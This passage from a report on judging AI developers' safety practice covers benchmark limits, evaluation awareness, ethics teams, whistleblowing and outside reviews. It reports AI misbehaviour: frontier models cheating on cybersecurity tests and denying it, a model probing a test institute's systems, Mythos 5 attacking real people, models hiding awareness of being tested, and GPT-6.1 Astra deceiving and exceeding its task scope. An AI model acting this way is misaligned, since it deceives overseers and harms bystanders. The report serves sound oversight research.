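For example, suppose five models have the same ranks on both lists, except that the third and fourth are swapped. The ranks of those two models each differ by 1, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and the computing power used in training. Anyone who knew how capable the models were could therefore have predicted much of the safety ranking without running the safety test. A company whose safety score rose from 70 to 80 might only have trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain in capability as progress on safety.

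A high correlation does not prove that the gain is worthless. A more capable model may make fewer errors about medicine, and its users are better off whatever the cause. The companies that spend most on computing power may also spend most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured safety well. Comparing models of similar capability would be more informative. If models at a certain level usually score 80 and one scores 88, the extra 8 points need another explanation, such as safety training or practice on the test questions. The correlations from 2024 may not hold for newer benchmarks, but anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation.

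A model can also get a high score by cheating, even if it lacks the property the benchmark is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. In one case, the institute had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

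Cheating on a capability test makes a model look more skilled than it is, so a company that used the score to decide on safeguards would err on the side of caution. But the cheating is also a worrying sign that the model may not stay within its instructions, which the score alone would not show.

### From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

An average score can hide failures that matter in practice. A model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests will help with 20,000 out of every million. If its errors are random, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

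*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently AI models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers, all at Google, tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

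The benchmark was designed to be difficult for models, with each group of questions based on one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and visual perception has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. But the same method would suit a safety benchmark, where a company could report how often its model refused every version of a request on every try, as well as the average refusal rate.

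Differences between the test and real life can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The best models beat experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting, but these results don't show that a novice with such a model could do an expert's work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and some had ten or fewer participants.

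About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five without (6.6%), and the difference is not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it over a long and complex task.

The trial is good evidence that expert-level benchmark scores don't mean a model can give novices expert-level help, but it does not show that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower success rate, no effect and more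 than double the success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and the trial did not test people who already had laboratory training. Its results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's later decision to treat several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably being tested. This is a particular problem for safety benchmarks, because a model that behaves well only in tests would score well and still be unsafe.

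Models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. This figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it could tell tests from real use, since it might consider the possibility just as often in its ordinary work. The figure also doesn't show whether the model changed its behaviour.

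Models may recognise tests without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an Anthropic system card on earlier UK AISI testing, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A researcher who searched only for explicit remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. Reading models' reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

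To look for evaluation awareness that a model's text doesn't show, Anthropic has an investigator use tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, with 6 or more meaning that it seems to have shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know which way to adjust the other safety results, or by how much.

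Researchers can measure the effect by changing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tends to elicit cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one deliberately chosen task, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, the Fable 5.2 result is consistent with earlier work by Hobbhahn (2025). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it.

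By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed wrong about what was being measured.

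These findings can be reconciled if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test measures. In the added line, peralice disclosed both that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour, which nearly gave away the objective. A model that guesses that a test is about safety may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the same test measures speed may ignore a warning it would otherwise have respected.

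A model that mistakes reality for a test can be dangerous. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model knew it was a test.

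### From good behaviour to responsible practice

Even if a model behaves well in use, the company may not deserve the credit. After the July incident, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness. The improved results would be evidence that Anthropic had done something about the problem if they came from better training, but little evidence of that if the newer models had only become better at spotting tests.

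Even a well-trained model is evidence of only part of a company's conduct. A refusal score does not measure how well the company protects the model from theft, whether managers listened to staff who wanted to delay the release, or how quickly the company responds when something goes wrong. A company could also train its model heavily on the kinds of requests in popular benchmarks and neglect everything else.

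A poor result can even be a sign of good conduct. Anthropic's figure of 43% comes from a method that looks for awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written text, and a company that searched only the text would probably have reported a lower number. Ranking companies by these figures would penalize the one that looked hardest. It would also penalize OpenAI for comparing tests with real use, since that comparison cast doubt on its own safety evaluations.

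A benchmark can reveal more about a company's conduct if the company commits to a threshold in advance. Suppose a company announces that it will release a model only if the model refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests. If the model then scores 91%, outsiders can see whether the company keeps its word. Without a threshold, the company can call almost any score acceptable after seeing it.

### The case for benchmarks

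Benchmarks still have advantages over interviews, expert judgement and a company's own account. Different people can put the same questions to different models and score the answers by the same rule, and outsiders can often do so without the company's permission if they can use the model. SecureBio's harder virology test, for example, showed progress in o3 that OpenAI's own score did not show. Peralice could test Fable 5.2 within days of its release.

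Benchmarks are better at exposing a false claim than at proving a true one. Suppose a company says that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests of a certain kind. An outsider tries 200 of them, and the model helps with 12. If the company's figure were right, the model would help with about two on average, and it would help with 12 or more in only about one in a million such tests. This small test is enough to show that the claim does not hold for those requests under those conditions. If the model had helped with only two, the outsider would have confirmed the claim for those 200 requests but learned little about requests worded differently.

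The company could reply that the outsider used the wrong settings or an unrepresentative set of requests. It can say this only if it never disclosed its own settings and requests, so publishing them lets others prove the company wrong. The missing information in Reuel and colleagues' collection therefore matters more than a lapse in record-keeping would.

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders check it, but the benchmark becomes less useful if developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* classes both Chatbot Arena and the company Scale AI as private evaluators, because they hide at least part of how they test models. It also warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on a leaderboard, which can happen even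 if no questions leak. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about 20% of their questions, enough for outsiders to judge what the test is like but not to re-run all of it.

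## Interviews and company histories on ethics and safety teams

Developers employ ethics and safety staff partly to decide what to do when a benchmark shows that a model behaves badly. A company with such staff probably has some expertise, spends some money on the problem and gives worried engineers someone to talk to, but it may still ignore what the staff recommend.

To hold the rest of the company to account, ethics and safety staff would need the authority to delay a release, or a right of appeal to someone who has it. They would also need a budget that the managers they criticise can't cut, and access to the board in case they object to a decision by the chief executive. They would need freedom to speak outside the company, because otherwise the public would hear only management's version. Outsiders learn whether staff have these powers mainly from interviews with them and from public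 disputes.

### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Fifteen had jobs with some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory roles. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason companies had created such jobs.

The researchers found that three beliefs shaped the work: that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market will reward the best solutions. An ethics process therefore had to resemble good engineering and use few resources. One research leader explained that colleagues would skip any process that added no value, "because they don't have to". An engineer admitted that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

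In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how good intentions fail to change products. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers' coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but senior leaders set the launch dates and product managers controlled the time and money. Ethics workers had no authority to order changes and could only try to persuade product teams. Those teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were most likely to delay the launch.

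Ethics workers had difficulty persuading others because companies judged employees by measures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern worked at a company whose business depended on keeping people engaged. His team had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw proof that strong. He had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on.

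A director at another large company was free to ignore its fairness team. He told the researchers that he had never needed to consult it, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ali and colleagues found that some interventions worked, especially when the ethics worker joined a project early or presented the problem as one of product quality. They don't conclude that ethics teams exist only for show. But success depended so much on personalities that an outsider who knew a company had an ethics team could not predict whether it had dealt with a particular problem.

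The sample is also far from random. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, but people with grievances may also have been keener to take part, so the study could make conditions look either better or worse than they were.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked practitioners which parts of their companies' structure helped or hindered them and what a better structure would look like. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which reviews earlier research, lists weak and unaccountable decision-making and a haphazard choice of projects among the major obstacles.

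These studies are now partly out of date. The researchers mostly interviewed ethics staff at large technology companies, before chatbots became the industry's main product. Safety staff at a frontier developer may have more influence, because they run tests that the company uses to decide whether to release a model. They may also face more pressure, because the company can lose its lead if it delays a release.

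A more recent review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI issues and that the work had become more routine, but that practitioners often still lacked training and organisational support. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they can observe the industry closely but also have an interest in how it is portrayed.

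Interviews were the most common method in the reviewed studies, used in 106 of them, while only two studies ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about how this work feels to the people who do it than about whether it makes products safer.

New procedures alone may achieve little. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve the templates, checklists and audits at one technology organisation. It drew on observations of meetings and interviews with two governance staff and three data scientists, and found that the bigger problem was that developers felt disconnected from these processes and resisted them. This is a small study of a single organisation, but its finding is close to what Metcalf and colleagues had heard six years earlier.

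### What happened to well-known teams

Google's Ethical AI team studied the social risks of AI, including the kinds of systems Google was building. Its main power was to publish research, and it needed the company's approval to do so. In late 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, one of the team's two leaders, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had objected to the paper. Google rejected the conditions and said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

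In February 2021 Google also fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take when they do this work.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. It could advise them, but a separate Office of Responsible AI set the company's rules. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in early 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer also reported that an executive had told the team about heavy pressure from the company's leadership to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it was still investing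 in responsible AI, and it kept the Office of Responsible AI.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

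Outsiders would have found it hard to check this pledge even if OpenAI had kept it, because they didn't know how much computing power the company had or how much of the 20% it meant to provide each year. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it referred to a fixed amount. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

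OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other jobs. The team had explained the company's mission to staff and the public. A spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation. But OpenAI was also filling safety posts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the nonprofit that controls the company to lead its work on AI resilience. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI.

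In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, which Beiermeister denied, and said the firing had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. The order of events is consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's account. To tell which is true, someone would need to see the complaint, the investigation and the messages between the people who made the decision.

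The companies' explanations for closing teams are plausible. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study wanted to join projects earlier, and moving safety staff into product teams might achieve that. It might also leave each of them working for a manager whose main aim is to launch. An outsider who knows only that a company has dissolved a team can't tell which of these happened. The closures do show that management could end these teams without anyone else's agreement.

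These histories probably give too bleak a picture, because disputes are most likely to become public when somebody leaves angry. When an executive quietly accepts the safety team's advice, the press doesn't report it. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

One exception came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous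 model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and one of how it reported its own actions.

This decision is better evidence than a safety team's job description, because it set back OpenAI's product plans. OpenAI had expected the model to power both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, within weeks, but it did not release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

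Still, OpenAI could have had commercial reasons for the decision, since customers don't want a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with powerful safety staff would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and a company with powerless staff would do so 45% of the time to protect its reputation. If the two kinds of company were equally common, seeing one shelve a model would raise the probability that its safety staff were powerful from 50% to 67%. The case would be more convincing if customers would never notice the danger, such as a model's ability to help a few experts build a biological weapon.

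OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company might have announced it anyway, and one case isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI usually discloses such decisions.

A fuller account would include both models' scores, the result OpenAI required and whether it set that requirement before the test. It would also identify who recommended shelving the model and who made the final decision. The case is evidence of a real internal check if Jain's team had the authority to stop the release. If the team could only advise, the case shows that it persuaded the chief executive on this occasion.

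### Who has the last word

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations about risks and safeguards. Leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. In Bovens's terms, the group can question the people who built a model and judge their answers, but leadership decides whether there are consequences.

There are reasons to let leadership decide. A safety group can be wrong, and a chief executive who makes the final decision can't blame the group for it. A veto might also tempt the chief executive to fill the group with agreeable people. But if leadership can override the group, someone outside management needs to know when it does.

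OpenAI has taken some steps towards this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If leadership overrode the group, a fairly large number of people could find out. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in September 2024 could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company.

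Outsiders can verify that these bodies exist, but they have little way to learn how often the group objected, how often leadership overruled it, or whether the committee stepped in. Google DeepMind is even harder to assess because, according to the index, it is unclear which body there, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. The same question will apply to the internal safety teams that six companies have promised to form under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

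Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust can choose and remove a majority of the board, and the company has to notify it of some major changes. It can also require external reviews, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what managers tell it. Since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, the Trust comes closer than an advisory group to being able to both question managers and impose consequences on them.

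The Trust has limits too. It acts through directors, which may be too slow when staff object to a release planned for the following week. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and stockholders can change the whole arrangement by a large enough majority. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders gets 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects.

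Anthropic announces new trustees, so outsiders can judge who they are, but whether the trustees use their power is much harder to judge. If a trust has never removed a director, its trustees might be passive, or their power might have made managers careful enough that the trustees never needed to remove one.

### Whether staff can speak outside the company

Because so much of this happens in private, the public depends on employees to reveal when a company ignores its safety staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For some, these shares made up most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the agreements. While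 the agreements were in force, the lack of public criticism from former staff was very weak evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators or within the company. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta still enforces such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

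The institute also graded each company's whistleblowing policy (its rules for employees who report wrongdoing). It used 29 criteria in five groups, with each criterion worth up to 10 points. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
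| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a company that scored 0 may have rules that it keeps private.

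The row of near-zeros is the most important part of the table. Meta earned its 2 by describing a training programme. No company scored anything for measuring how many reports it received, how it resolved them and whether the people who made them suffered for it, or for having an outsider certify its system. The public has no figures on how the written policies work in practice. Practice can differ widely from policy, as when Meta, which got a middling score for its written policy, took legal action to silence a former employee.

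When the survey asked whether its whistleblowing policy protects people who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, OpenAI answered "Full", meaning broad protection. But it added that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, which would not include a newspaper. OpenAI also left former employees unticked on a list of the people its policy protects from retaliation. On a list of the concerns the policy explicitly covers, it did not tick misleading statements to regulators or the public about what its AI can do. An employee who thought a system card was misleading might therefore be unsure whether the policy applied, although some state laws now give separate protection.

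Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally challenge a safety decision. A panel considers the objection, and an employee who disagrees with the outcome can appeal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends borrowing this process. By contrast, among the AI companies, only Google scored any points for a right to appeal the result of an investigation. The paper also warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using such channels, even at agencies that prohibit retaliation, so a formal right may still go unused.

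### Why staff numbers reveal little

Power inside a company is hard to observe, and few current figures exist even for the number of safety staff. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Of the other companies that answered the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

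Older figures show how much the reported size of a safety or ethics staff depends on who is counted. In May 2023, two months after the news that it had closed its ethics and society team, Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. Only 129 of them did so full-time. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI could report many more safety staff by including those who work to stop people from misusing its current products.

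Growth in the number of safety staff can also mislead. If a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees while its safety staff grows from 100 to 150, the safety staff's share of employees falls from 10% to 5%. In May 2021, three months after it fired Mitchell, Google announced that it would double its responsible AI team to 200 people. More researchers may well have produced better research, but their number had no bearing on whether Google would let them publish findings it disliked, which was the issue in the dispute.

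More useful figures would be how many times in the past year a company's safety staff asked for a delay and how many times they got one. A company could publish these without revealing anything about how its models work. Someone independent would still have to talk to the staff, because those who expect to be refused may stop asking.

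## Reviews by outside evaluators with access to company information

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, so they could test claims that readers of a system card cannot check. But they needed Anthropic's permission to do this, and the company kept some control over what they could see and publish.

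### The terms of access

Some evaluators see only the developer's written argument, while others can also study the evidence behind it, use the models and question the people who built them.

An evaluator that takes a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work in the autumn but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, while taxpayers fund the government institutes that test models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to do another review, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

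Companies can also limit what an evaluator publishes, through a right to veto publication or a narrower right to redact non-public information. Redactions are less harmful if the evaluator can tell readers about them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. Such a notice lets readers know that evidence is missing, but not whether the company removed it because it would help rivals or because it was embarrassing.

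The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied widely:

| Work | What METR could use | What companies could keep out of print |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on four companies, published in May | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review |
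| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Any non-public information |
| Continuing access at Anthropic, announced in October | Company equipment and internal tools | Certain sensitive findings |

The continuing access followed Dario Amodei's promise in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees also have workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

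Good access does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Her organisation is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

METR's work in 2025 was narrower in scope. METR's Lucas Sato said that the public report on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that year left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of this had affected the conclusions. Such a list lets readers judge roughly how much they are missing.

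### Anthropic's risk reports up to May 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that they might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR thought the pilot was much closer than earlier work to the outside scrutiny it wanted, but said that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

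In its next review, in March 2026, METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version of a similar report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised one received on 3 March, and published an appendix on the differences between its two reviews. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. METR also assessed the redactions against four criteria, which gave readers a second opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove the material.

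In May METR published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

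The miscount probably mattered little by itself. In an invented example, a company asks 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all say no. The company could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of its staff would say yes. If one of the 16 never answered, that limit would rise only to about 18%, so the small sample creates much more uncertainty than the missing answer.

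The miscount matters mainly as an example of an error that outside evaluators can find only with access to company information. The public report only summarised the survey, so its readers couldn't check the count against the answers. The error also made the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion look slightly stronger than it was, although one mistake is not enough to show bias.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work, and that could also contribute to a catastrophe.

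METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. But after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

A summary such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" easily obscures this distinction. METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but its reasons for agreeing count against the quality of Anthropic's report. METR could also use evidence from outside Anthropic because the model was publicly available. If a company used a model only internally, the public would have no experience with it, and the company's evidence would matter much more.

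Anthropic responded by planning changes to the report. METR reviewed the planned changes but advised readers to use its original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. In the updated review, METR noted that the risk report still relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Unlike in March, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

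### The August report and its October review

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026, in mid-August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is, found that two of the four risk ratings had worsened, although none was higher than "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in one of its safeguards that it had missed for eleven months.

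That disclosure shows a company's own report can contain unwelcome news. It also shows why outsiders might want to check for themselves, because the earlier assessment relied on a safeguard that was not working as Anthropic believed.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not, and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, but a request from the Trust would have done more for accountability, because the reviewers would have been responding to a body that can remove most of the board rather than working only by arrangement with management.

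METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they would probably not have caught a mistake like the miscounted survey answer.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, revealed more because METR could compare the public report with a private version and internal data.

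The section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. According to the public version of the report, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the version in force since July sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than something like faster growth in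 computing power.

The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

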